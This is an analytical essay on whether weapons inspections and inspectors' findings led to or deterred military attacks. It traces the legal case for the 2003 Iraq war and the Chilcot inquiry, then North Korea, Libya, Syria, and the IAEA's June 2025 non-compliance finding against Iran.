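### The legal case and the Chilcot inquiry

The two governments did not claim that an inspection report authorised the invasion. In his *Letter dated 20 March 2003* (2003), the US ambassador, John Negroponte, built the legal case out of older resolutions:

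1. In Resolution 678 of 1990, the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area.
2. In Resolution 687 of 1991, it made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire.
3. Once Iraq materially breaches that condition, the ceasefire no longer holds, and states may again use the force that Resolution 678 allowed.
4. In Resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a last chance, which Iraq did not take.

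Negroponte pointed out that the coalition had relied on this argument before and that the Secretary-General had accepted it in January 1993. He did not mention UNMOVIC or the IAEA. Greenstock mentioned them only to say that Iraq had failed to cooperate with them.

Step three is the weakest. In 1990 the Council authorised force against an army occupying Kuwait, and that army had left long before 2003. The Council had also set the terms of the ceasefire, so it is odd that two of its fifteen members could declare them void. Russia's ambassador had objected to the 1998 bombing on much the same ground. Step four skips the assessment that paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441 calls for. Supporters of the argument reply that the Council met and discussed the inspectors' reports, and that members who wanted a compulsory second vote had failed to get that requirement into the text.

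The United States and Britain tried to get a second Security Council resolution. Britain proposed six tests that Iraq would have to pass by a deadline, including interviews with 30 scientists abroad and an account of its anthrax. The sponsors gave up when France announced that it would veto any ultimatum. *U.S., U.K., Spain Will Not Call for U.N. Security Council Vote* quotes Greenstock reserving the sponsors' right to "take their own steps" to disarm Iraq. Blair blamed the French veto threat, but the sponsors had not secured a majority of the Council either.

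The official British inquiry led by Sir John Chilcot, which reported in July 2016, traced how the government reached its legal view. In mid-January 2003 the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, told Blair he would need a further resolution. By 7 March Goldsmith thought there was a "reasonable case" that force would be lawful without one, though a new resolution would be safer. He warned that this case required hard evidence of Iraqi non-compliance and that the views of UNMOVIC and the IAEA would be highly significant. Civil servants and the armed forces then pressed him for a plain answer, and he concluded that the "better view" was that force would be lawful. On 14 March he asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches, and Blair did so the next day.

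Goldsmith's advice implied that the inspectors' evidence should weigh heavily, but Blair made the decisive finding himself. The Chilcot inquiry could not establish his precise basis for it. The inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal, which it considered a matter for an international court, but it called the way the government had settled the question "far from satisfactory". It also concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that acting without majority support in the Security Council undermined the Council's authority.

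In Britain, the findings probably helped to cause the war. Blair relied on Iraq's failure to satisfy inspectors both to keep his majority, which he risked losing, and to obtain the legal opinion he needed. The House of Commons backed him by 412 votes to 149. It is much harder to argue that the findings were a cause in Washington. On 17 March, ten days after the most favourable reports so far, Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, a demand that Iraq could not meet by cooperating with UNMOVIC. The UN withdrew its inspectors on the 18th with help from the Iraqi authorities, as Blix recalled in his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003). On the 19th he presented the Council with UNMOVIC's plan for completing its work, and the war began the same day.

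### Why the invaders distrusted Iraq

Blair and Powell had good reasons not to take Iraq's word. After the Gulf War, Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. It issued a series of "full and final" declarations, and Blair reminded the Commons that each had proved false. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then had to admit to far more than UNSCOM had found in four years of inspections. So when Blix found nothing in 2003, it was fair to ask whether Iraq was still hiding weapons.

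Iraq had admitted UNMOVIC only under threat. Blair told Parliament that Saddam Hussein responded only to "250,000 allied troops on his doorstep". The inspectors partly agreed. Blix thought that his relatively easy access "may well be due to the strong outside pressure", and ElBaradei wondered whether pressure explained Iraq's new openness in early March. A government could not keep an army in the region indefinitely, and if it sent the troops home, Iraq might refuse inspectors again, as it had in 1998. The Security Council had also put the burden of proof on Iraq. Blix would not describe Iraq's cooperation as immediate, so on a strict reading of the Council's terms, Iraq had missed its final opportunity.

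These points justify suspicion, and perhaps a deadline, but they do not establish that Iraq still had weapons. Blair rightly cited Hussein Kamal's defection as evidence of deceit, but Kamal had also told UNSCOM in August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on his orders. Newsweek had published that part of his testimony weeks before the invasion. The success of the military threat was a reason to keep up the pressure, but also to give inspectors more time. Blix was asking for months, and he was making more progress in March than he had in January. Blair replied that France would accept no ultimatum, and that without one Iraq would return to its old habits. That was a reasonable fear, but by then Iraq was destroying missiles and letting inspectors interview scientists alone, and the invasion ended the inspections before they could show whether this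 cooperation would last.

### What Iraq was hiding

UNMOVIC was ready to return after the war, but the United States gave the search to its own Iraq Survey Group, a CIA-directed team of more than a thousand people. Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, led the group when it issued its main report in the autumn of 2004. He concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had probably destroyed its remaining biological agent soon afterwards. His teams found only some old, abandoned chemical munitions. Duelfer also judged that Saddam Hussein meant to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran, but found no written plan to do so.

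Iraq's claim that it had destroyed its banned weapons was therefore broadly true, but Iraq was largely to blame for not being believed. It had destroyed the weapons secretly in 1991, with no inspectors present and few records, to hide how many there had been. In 2003, it was digging up old bombs to help UNMOVIC work out how many it had destroyed, and proposing tests to measure how much anthrax it had poured into the ground.

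*Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), an article by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer in the journal International Security, uses captured Iraqi records to examine the predicament of a state that has cheated and then stopped. Confessing proves that the state lied before and may bring punishment for things it no longer has, while keeping quiet lets others go on believing that it is still cheating. Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq never escaped this dilemma, partly because its leaders doubted that honesty would earn them anything, and partly because they could not make their own officials carry out orders to cooperate.

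Iraq's leaders had some reason to doubt that cooperation would end sanctions. In March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. Iraq's confessions after Kamal's defection had not ended sanctions either, and its critics used those confessions as proof that its previous declarations were lies. According to the Survey Group, Saddam Hussein once told his colleagues that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

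The Survey Group learned that Iraqi scientists had dumped some of the country's anthrax in 1991 within sight of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and were too frightened to tell him. They could not give UNMOVIC a full account without first telling him what they had done. Their fear was therefore part of the reason Blix could not trace the anthrax that Powell cited to the Security Council.

The captured material supports this very strongly on the concealment of past programmes. On a recording of a meeting in the spring of 1995, Hussein Kamal tells Saddam Hussein that Iraq has misled the UN about its weapons, imports and production. The evidence is also quite strong for the last months before the war. *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), an article by Woods, Lacey and Murray, who studied the records for the US military, describes how Iraqi units received orders in 2002 to search their camps for any chemical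 agents. It interprets these orders as a real attempt to comply, which American analysts, after a decade of deception, took for a cover-up. Powell had drawn the same conclusion when he played the Council an intercepted conversation about "forbidden ammo". To outside observers, an army clearing out old shells so that inspectors will find none looks much the same whether it is disarming or hiding them.

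The evidence on motive is much weaker, and it points in several directions. A common explanation has been that Saddam Hussein was bluffing to make Iran believe he still had weapons. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this fits the records poorly. But Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had kept inspectors out mainly because they would have shown Iran where it could do Iraq the most damage. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, recalled that Saddam had privately admitted to having no weapons but refused to remove all doubt in public, in case Israel attacked. Both men were prisoners when they talked and had reasons to present their conduct as prudent defence. Saddam's taped remarks to his ministers may not reveal what he thought either.

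Still, each of these accounts describes a government that expected to be less safe once outsiders knew the truth, even though the truth was that it had disarmed. Fear of punishment best explains the 1990s, when Iraq was still concealing real programmes and could expect each admission to prolong the sanctions. Fear of exposing its weakness or its buildings is at least as plausible an explanation for its refusal of inspectors after the 1998 strikes. Both fears are hard to separate from Duelfer's finding that Saddam Hussein hoped to build weapons again, since that hope would also have made him want inspectors to know as little as possible. He eventually let them in and cooperated more each month, but Iraq was invaded anyway. North Korea's government was soon citing this in its own defence.

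## North Korea, Libya and Syria: what other states did under threat of attack

On 6 April 2003, seventeen days after the invasion of Iraq began, North Korea's Foreign Ministry said that the war had shown how dangerous inspections were. By then North Korea had been in dispute with inspectors for more than ten years, and it had expelled them the previous December. Its earlier conduct is therefore the best guide to whether the Iraq war changed its policy.

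### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it declared that in 1990 it had separated a small quantity of plutonium, a metal used in bombs, from damaged fuel rods. The rods came from a small reactor at Yongbyon, its nuclear research centre. Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste. Laboratory analyses of plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match.

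Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that North Korea's nuclear waste and plutonium were like two gloves that did not match (IAEA 1993). The waste indicated plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the plutonium indicated waste that it had not shown. North Korea had apparently separated plutonium several times rather than once. The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or to the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

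The inspectors looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix put its volume at about 200 cubic metres per kilogram of plutonium. A foreign government, which he called only "a third party", gave the Agency satellite pictures of two suspicious sites at Yongbyon. Two Agency officials had already visited one of them, a building North Korea described as a one-storey military store. The pictures, taken during construction, showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, someone had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

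North Korea insisted that both places were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, a procedure the Agency had never used at an undeclared site. The Board of Governors looked at the satellite pictures in a closed session and backed him on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance, added that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and reported both conclusions to the Security Council.

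North Korea's announcement therefore came before the finding, although its government had expected it. In its statement of 12 March, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the government predicted that the United States would use a refusal as grounds to bring the matter to the Security Council and demand sanctions. It also argued that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage and begin "the full exposure of all our military installations", with Washington demanding one site today and another tomorrow. Many states with a powerful enemy might give the same reason for refusing. The government also complained that American nuclear threats grew with each inspection. The United States and South Korea had suspended their large annual military exercise, Team Spirit, before the inspections started, and had just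 resumed it.

This is a clear expression of a chilling effect, made more than five years before anyone bombed Iraq on the basis of Butler's report. The fear of spying had some basis, since an intelligence service had helped to choose the sites. But Blix had offered to discuss arrangements that would protect military secrets during the visits, and North Korea refused to discuss special inspections at all. Fear of spying also cannot explain the laboratory results, which came from material that North Korea had handed over. The simplest explanation for the buried floor and the new trees is that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. Its government may well have feared espionage too, but to hide the plutonium it would have had to keep inspectors away from those two places anyway.

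### The planned strike and the freeze

Over the next year North Korea let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. By December 1993 Blix reported that this gave no meaningful assurance. In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from the reactor. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the way it did this kept inspectors from establishing whether the fuel was the reactor's first load, as North Korea claimed. If it was the second, North Korea could have extracted plutonium from the first. On 10 June the Board declared that North Korea was widening its non-compliance and cut off all assistance except medical assistance. Three days later North Korea withdrew from the Agency.

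The United States "seriously contemplated military action", according to the International Peace Institute (2010), a research organisation in New York. The Defense Secretary, William Perry, had a plan to destroy the plants at Yongbyon with precision weapons. He expected the raid to succeed but thought it might start a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul. The immediate concern was the unloaded fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The Board's findings had brought the dispute before the Security Council and would have helped Washington defend a strike, but they were more than a year old when the planning became urgent.

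President Clinton chose to press for UN sanctions first, although North Korea had warned that it would treat them as an act of war. On 16 June, while he and his advisers were discussing reinforcements for South Korea, former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had offered to freeze the nuclear programme and let the remaining inspectors stay.

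North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and its plutonium plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two large power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and for deliveries of heavy fuel oil until the reactors were ready. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, the agreement allowed the IAEA to monitor the freeze immediately. The IAEA's other routine inspections would resume once the parties signed a supply contract for the new reactors. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete.

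That timetable put off the dispute over the two hidden sites. Inspectors lived at Yongbyon for eight years and could see that the frozen plants were idle, but they never learned how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992. The Agency and North Korea held 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main questions. In 2000 the Agency estimated that checking the original declaration would take three or four years, but North Korea would not discuss a programme of work.

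The threat of force in 1994 probably helped produce cooperation, though only at sites that North Korea had already declared. It is hard to tell how much the threat contributed, because North Korea also gained two reactors, free oil and a promise of formal assurances against American nuclear weapons. The timing also mattered, because Washington had not yet attacked and Kim Il Sung could still expect that making a concession would prevent the raid, much as Iraq could when it readmitted inspectors in November 1998.

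### Whether Iraq changed North Korea's policy

The freeze broke down in the autumn of 2002. In October Washington announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. But in a public statement of 25 October, collected in Hayes and Bruce's *Supporting Online Material* (2011), North Korea's Foreign Ministry complained that the American envoy had produced no evidence. It also accused Washington of failing to deliver the reactors, demanding inspections earlier than the agreement required, and making North Korea a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. It claimed that North Korea was therefore entitled to nuclear weapons and to "any type of weapon more powerful than that".

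The international consortium that supplied the oil stopped deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze. Ten days later it began cutting the Agency's seals, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. In January it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The state news agency, KCNA (2003), said that North Korea had joined the treaty largely to remove the American nuclear threat. On 12 February the Board made another finding and referred the matter to the Security Council.

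North Korea expelled its inspectors before the invasion of Iraq, so the invasion cannot have caused the expulsion. North Korea did have reason to expect a war, because President Bush had grouped it with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil" in January 2002 and had been publicly threatening Iraq for months. But at the time of the expulsion, UNMOVIC had been at work in Iraq for exactly one month, and nobody could yet tell whether inspections there would prevent a war.

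VOA's *North Korea Warns UN Security Council Not to Consider Sanctions* (2003) dates the North Korean statement about Iraq to 6 April, and the fullest English text is in the Nautilus Institute's news digest, *NAPSNet Daily Report 07 April, 2003* (2003). A Foreign Ministry spokesman was protesting against a Security Council meeting, due three days later, on North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argued that the United States had used the Council's discussion of Iraq as an excuse for war and now meant to do the same to North Korea. He said the war showed that "disarming through inspection" brings on an attack instead of preventing one. The lesson he drew from Iraq was that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could keep the country safe, and that even a non-aggression treaty with Washington would not.

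Most of the evidence suggests that the spokesman was justifying a policy that already existed. He was objecting to a particular meeting, and it suited him to present any Council discussion as the first step to an invasion. North Korea had claimed a right to nuclear weapons in October and had already expelled the inspectors. Its army-first doctrine was older still. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* (2003) reprints a party newspaper article, published the day after the invasion began, that credits the doctrine to Kim Jong Il's leadership in the 1990s. The Institute was not sure that the "deterrent force" meant nuclear weapons, since the phrase might refer only to that doctrine.

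There is some evidence that North Korea's position really changed. In October it called for a non-aggression treaty with the United States, and it kept asking for security guarantees through the winter. In April it dismissed such a treaty as worthless. One American analyst, speaking anonymously to the New York Times, compared the shift to an earthquake and thought that hardly any North Korean policy of the past decade had survived.

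On 12 April 2003 North Korea's foreign ministry, which had insisted on talks with the United States alone, announced that the country would "not stick to any particular dialogue format" if Washington changed its policy, according to the text in Disarmament Diplomacy. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 14 April, 2003* (2003) records that South Korea's national security adviser, Ra Jong-yil, thought the Iraq war had played a part in the concession, while other officials gave more credit to Chinese and Russian pressure. If Ra was right, the invasion had made North Korea readier to negotiate in the same month that its government was citing the invasion as a reason never to disarm. The Security Council meeting that the ministry's spokesman had called a "prelude to war" ended with the Council expressing concern.

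North Korea's later conduct also counts against taking the statement at face value. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The following February it agreed at talks with five other governments to shut down Yongbyon, and in July 2007 it let the IAEA back in. The inspectors confirmed that five facilities had stopped operating and put seals on them. Whatever North Korea had learned from Iraq, it was willing to admit inspectors to known sites once it had shown that it possessed a bomb and could get something in return. The inspectors left again in April 2009, when North Korea ended all cooperation with the IAEA. In September 2015 the IAEA's Director General reported that the Agency still could not carry out verification there.

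The invasion of Iraq may still have hardened opinion in Pyongyang. There are no minutes of Kim Jong Il's discussions, and officials may have believed their argument even if they also used it for effect. But the argument was partly about disarmament. "Disarming through inspection" combines giving up weapons with letting outsiders check, and a government can have good reason to fear the first without fearing the second. Libya's experience shows the difference.

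### Libya and the danger of disarming

Libya had bought uranium enrichment equipment and designs for a bomb from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. On 19 December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he was giving up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and would accept inspection. He had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March, when they were about to invade Iraq. In October the two governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

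The invasion of Iraq may have hurried Gaddafi's decision to disarm, but he had been trying for years to escape the sanctions that followed the 1988 bombing of a passenger jet over Lockerbie. Libyan envoys had raised the possibility of giving up weapons in talks with American officials in 1999. Libya also stood to gain trade, oil investment and normal relations. The threat of force may have helped to produce cooperation, as it did in North Korea in 1994, but in both cases the threat came with a reward.

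Libya admitted that it had broken its safeguards agreement for years, so the IAEA's Board had to report it to the Security Council. On 10 March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance, but it asked the Director General to report the matter to the Council for information only, and it commended Libya for what it had done to put things right. The Security Council then welcomed Libya's decision instead of threatening it. The Board could therefore make the same legal finding that it had made against North Korea and use it to show other governments that they could benefit from admitting violations.

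When American officials held up Libya as an example in January 2004, a North Korean spokesman replied that expecting his country to follow it was "as foolish as expecting a shower from a clear sky" (UPI, 2004). At that point Libya had come to no harm after agreeing to give up its weapons programmes.

In February 2011 an uprising began against Gaddafi, and his forces tried to crush it. On 17 March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. It also approved a no-fly zone, an arms embargo and a freeze on Libyan government assets abroad (Lithuania, *Foreign Ministry's Statement Regarding the Implementation of the UN Security Council Resolution*). American, French and British forces began bombing two days later. Gaddafi lost power in August, and rebels killed him in October.

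On 22 March, three days into the bombing of Libya, North Korea's Foreign Ministry called the attack "a serious lesson" in the need for strong self-defence, according to the Deccan Herald. *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, published in the sympathetic American communist paper Workers World, includes a longer extract. In it, the ministry's spokesman claimed that Washington had "coaxed" Libya into disarming with sweet words about guaranteed security and better relations. *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings* (Hwang, 2011) reports that Mark Toner, a US State Department spokesman, rejected the claim the same day and told North Korea to keep its own promise to disarm.

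Toner was right that nobody bombed Libya for having disarmed. The United States and its allies intervened over the treatment of Libyan civilians, and the inspectors' findings, including that of 2004, played no part. But his denial does not answer a more modest version of North Korea's argument, that the allies might not have dared to intervene if Libya had possessed nuclear weapons. Some Western commentators had made the same point with relief. The Asia Foundation (2011) recalled a New York Times analysis from early March about how much easier it was to deal with a Libya that had no nuclear programme. In it an unnamed South Korean predicted that a collapsing North Korean government would threaten to use its weapons, and that even a bluff would change everyone's plans.

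Gaddafi may not have lost much protection by abandoning his nuclear programme. Much of his enrichment equipment was still in crates in 2003, and he might not have had a bomb by 2011. Whatever danger there was came from lacking the weapon, not from admitting inspectors. If Libya had never had a nuclear programme and inspectors had found nothing, NATO could have bombed it just as easily. India has nuclear weapons and also admits IAEA inspectors to many of its civilian reactors, and their visits do not make it noticeably easier to attack.

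This distinction may be little comfort to a government asked to give up its weapons, since inspectors would be there to confirm that it had done so. It can refuse them because of what happened in Libya, even if it does not fear that they will spy or that anyone will misuse their reports. Changing how inspectors are recruited or how their reports are handled would not reassure such a government. Libya's example matters much less to states that do not want such weapons.

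North Korea's fear of disarming seems to predate Libya's example. Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father at the end of 2011, ordered a nuclear test. A week after it, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites 'Tragedy' of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*, KCNA said the "tragic consequences" for states that had abandoned their programmes proved North Korea "very far-sighted". But North Korea had chosen to keep its programme before Libya could have influenced it.

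### Syria and its chemical weapons

Syria is the clearest case of a government that admitted inspectors because it expected to be bombed. On 21 August 2013, during its civil war, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. A UN team was already in the city to investigate earlier allegations of chemical weapons use. On 31 August, the day the team left, President Barack Obama announced that he had decided to strike Syria but would first ask Congress to approve. He relied on American intelligence assessments that the Syrian government was responsible. The UN team reported on 16 September that sarin had been used, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had used it.

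On 9 September 2013 a reporter asked the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but said he did not expect him to. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea that day, and Syria accepted it. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a timetable for destroying the arsenal, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Inspectors from the treaty's enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), began work in Damascus at the start of October. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country by ship in June 2014.

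Syria had refused for two decades to join the treaty, then reversed its position within a week of Kerry's remark. The timing is hard to explain without the threatened strike. The threat worked even though Congress looked likely to reject a strike, perhaps because Russia also wanted to prevent one and could help guarantee the bargain. Assad knew what he had to do to avoid an attack and, unlike Iraq's government in March 2003, had reason to think that the United States would hold back if he did it.

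The threat of attack brought inspectors to the sites Syria declared, as it had at Yongbyon, but Syria did not disclose everything. OPCW experts spent years questioning its declaration, found traces of nerve agents that the declaration had not mentioned, and never accepted it as accurate and complete. Government forces also went on using chlorine, and later sarin, against rebel-held towns.

On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed scores of people in the northern Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it believed the attack had been launched. The OPCW confirmed the use of sarin at the end of June, and a joint panel of the OPCW and the UN blamed the Syrian government in October. On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens in Douma, near Damascus, and on 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites. An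 OPCW team was only then arriving in Syria and did not reach the scene of the attack for another week. In March 2019 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the attacker had used chlorine, and in January 2023 a separate OPCW team held the Syrian air force responsible.

The governments that attacked Syria in 2017 and 2018 relied on their own intelligence, not on inspection findings. They did not wait for the inspectors, who later supported the main accusation in both cases. One of the sites bombed in 2018 was a research centre in the Barzah district of Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited it twice in 2017 and reported no activity there inconsistent with the treaty. A short visit cannot prove what happens in a laboratory for the rest of the year, so the three governments that bombed the centre may have had better information. But the favourable reports did not protect the building,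 as a state admitting inspectors might have hoped.

These strikes had little visible effect on Syria's cooperation in either direction. Syria was withholding information before 2017 and continued to do so afterward. After the Douma attack, it refused to admit the OPCW team responsible for identifying the perpetrators. A government that had used chemical weapons would have wanted to keep that team out even without the strikes.

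Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. Within days Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, warned that such strikes could spread contamination and destroy evidence. The new government nevertheless received Arias in February 2025, and from March it took OPCW teams to sites that Assad had never declared. Arias estimated that more than a hundred places might be connected with chemical weapons, several times as many as Syria had listed.

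Syria's new leaders gave inspectors far better access than Assad had, while Israel was still bombing their country. They wanted economic sanctions lifted, and the secrets they were exposing belonged to Assad, their enemy. Their choice is some evidence that a government's willingness to admit inspectors depends more on what it has to hide than on the risk that someone will attack the sites it opens. But they were disclosing the remains of a programme they did not want to keep, whereas Iran valued its programme and meant to continue it when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025.

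## The June 2025 finding against Iran and the Israeli and US strikes

The IAEA began investigating undeclared nuclear work in Iran in 2002, and its Board of Governors first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. The following February the Board reported the matter to the Security Council, which later imposed sanctions. No state attacked Iran over that finding. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear work for up to fifteen years in return for sanctions relief. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments in stages in May 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

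Unlike North Korea, Iran let inspectors stay. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) cites IAEA figures for 2024, when 493 of the 682 inspections in the 32 states that had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force took place in Iran. But inspectors could visit only declared sites, and in June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the Agency had installed under the 2015 deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge (an unbroken record of what a state has and where) about Iran's centrifuge production and did not expect to restore it.

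### What the inspectors reported on 31 May

In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment of Iran's undeclared nuclear material. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as document GOV/2025/25. Nine of its 22 pages concerned four sites linked to secret work Iran had done about twenty years earlier. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reviews the findings site by site.

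At Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, Iranian scientists processed natural uranium metal at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources, small devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. They tested the devices with explosives. At Marivan, an outdoor testing ground, Iran conducted four explosive tests of a full-size implosion system, the arrangement of high explosive that squeezes a bomb's core. Varamin was a pilot plant for converting uranium. Turquzabad was a warehouse yard in Tehran where Iran kept equipment or material from the other sites until 2018, when it moved some to places the Agency does not know.

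Iran had demolished or cleaned up all four sites. Inspectors who reached Lavisan-Shian in 2004 found nothing left to sample, but they later found man-made uranium particles at each of the other three. The Agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It also could not account for some of the uranium from experiments in the 1990s, in which Iran had secretly made about 10 kilograms of uranium metal. The Agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the missing uranium, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards. The quantity was small, and unenriched uranium cannot be used as the core of a bomb, so the tests were the more serious discovery.

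Albright and colleagues also drew attention to the report's disclosure that the Agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential Agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. Iran called the claim slander and demanded a retraction. Governments had often worried that inspectors might pass information to a state's enemies, but this leak had benefited the state under inspection.

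Grossi reported that the sites had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. He did not name it, but Albright and colleagues identify it as the Amad Plan, Iran's effort to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* quotes him as reporting "no credible indications" that such a programme currently existed. American intelligence agencies held a similar view. But Grossi also expressed concern about former Iranian officials who had talked publicly about their country's ability to build a weapon. He could not give an assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful unless Iran answered the open questions.

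These statements are compatible, because inspectors saw no sign of a current weapons programme but also saw much less of Iran than they had before 2021. Albright and colleagues disliked the word "structured" because they thought Iran had continued some weapons work after 2003 in a smaller, better-hidden form, which a sentence about structured programmes did not rule out. They had long argued for a harder line on Iran and wanted the Board to refer it to the Security Council at once.

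Iran answered on 3 June with an 18-page note. Iran argued that in December 2015 the Board had closed the file on the country's past work, and that the new report relied on forgeries from Israel, which had sabotaged Iranian sites and killed Iranian scientists. It attributed the uranium particles to saboteurs. It also said that the city of Tehran had cleared Lavisan-Shian for a road and that people scavenging for scrap iron had pulled down a building at Marivan.

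The complaint about Israel has some merit. The Agency holds a copy of Iran's nuclear archive, which Israeli agents removed from Tehran in 2018, so a government that was preparing to attack Iran had supplied part of the evidence against it. Iraq and North Korea had made similar complaints. But the inspectors found the uranium particles in samples they took themselves, and the Agency did not find Iran's explanations for the particles technically credible. The Arms Control Association also rejected the argument about 2015. The Board closed its inquiry into weapons work that year, but Iran still had to account for its uranium.

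The Agency's other report of 31 May covered Iran's current enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need up to 5 per cent, and weapons usually about 90 per cent. On 17 May Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, 133.8 kilograms more than in February. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level. Grossi acknowledged that enrichment under safeguards was "not prohibited per se" but called the stockpile a serious concern.

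Israel's government used the reports on the day they reached the Board. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran secretly enriching enough uranium for nine nuclear weapons, IAEA report says* quotes the office of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu as claiming that Iran was "totally determined to complete its nuclear weapons program". Grossi had not reported that Iran had such a programme. The newspaper's "secretly" was also wrong, because inspectors had verified all the 60 per cent material that came out of the two plants making it. The prime minister's office had a stronger case when it argued that enrichment to that level had no civilian justification, as The Media Line's *Iran Denounces UN Nuclear Watchdog Report* records. Iran claimed that its enrichment matched the technical needs of a peaceful programme, but it had no power reactor that needed such fuel.

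### The vote of 12 June

The United States, Britain, France and Germany put a resolution to the Board, which adopted it on 12 June as GOV/2025/38. Nineteen members, only just over half of the Board, voted for it. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained, and two did not vote, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance (paragraph 3), and that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons (paragraph 4). It said that the Director General's inability to give assurance raised questions for the Security Council (paragraph 5), but it put off deciding when to report to the Council and what the report would contain (paragraph 6). Diplomats told Reuters that reporting Iran to the Council would take a second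 resolution, as it had in 2006, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

The Board therefore found that Iran was refusing to explain past secret work, and that inspectors could not rule out more serious activity. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The resolution repeated Grossi's adverse conclusions at length in its preamble but nowhere mentioned his assessment that there were no credible indications of a current programme.

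In paragraph 11 the Board stressed its support for a diplomatic solution, "including the talks between the United States and Iran". Those talks had begun in April with Oman as mediator, and the next round was due on 15 June.

According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the sponsors told the Board that it had given Iran every opportunity for six years, and that the safeguards system could survive only if member states held one another to their obligations. They described the delay in reporting to the Security Council as a "final opportunity" for Iran, and said that if Iran cooperated, the Board could consider finding that it had put matters right. The Security Council had offered Iraq a "final opportunity" in 2002, with a timetable and a new inspectorate. Iran had less than a day before Israel attacked, though the sponsors may not have known that it would.

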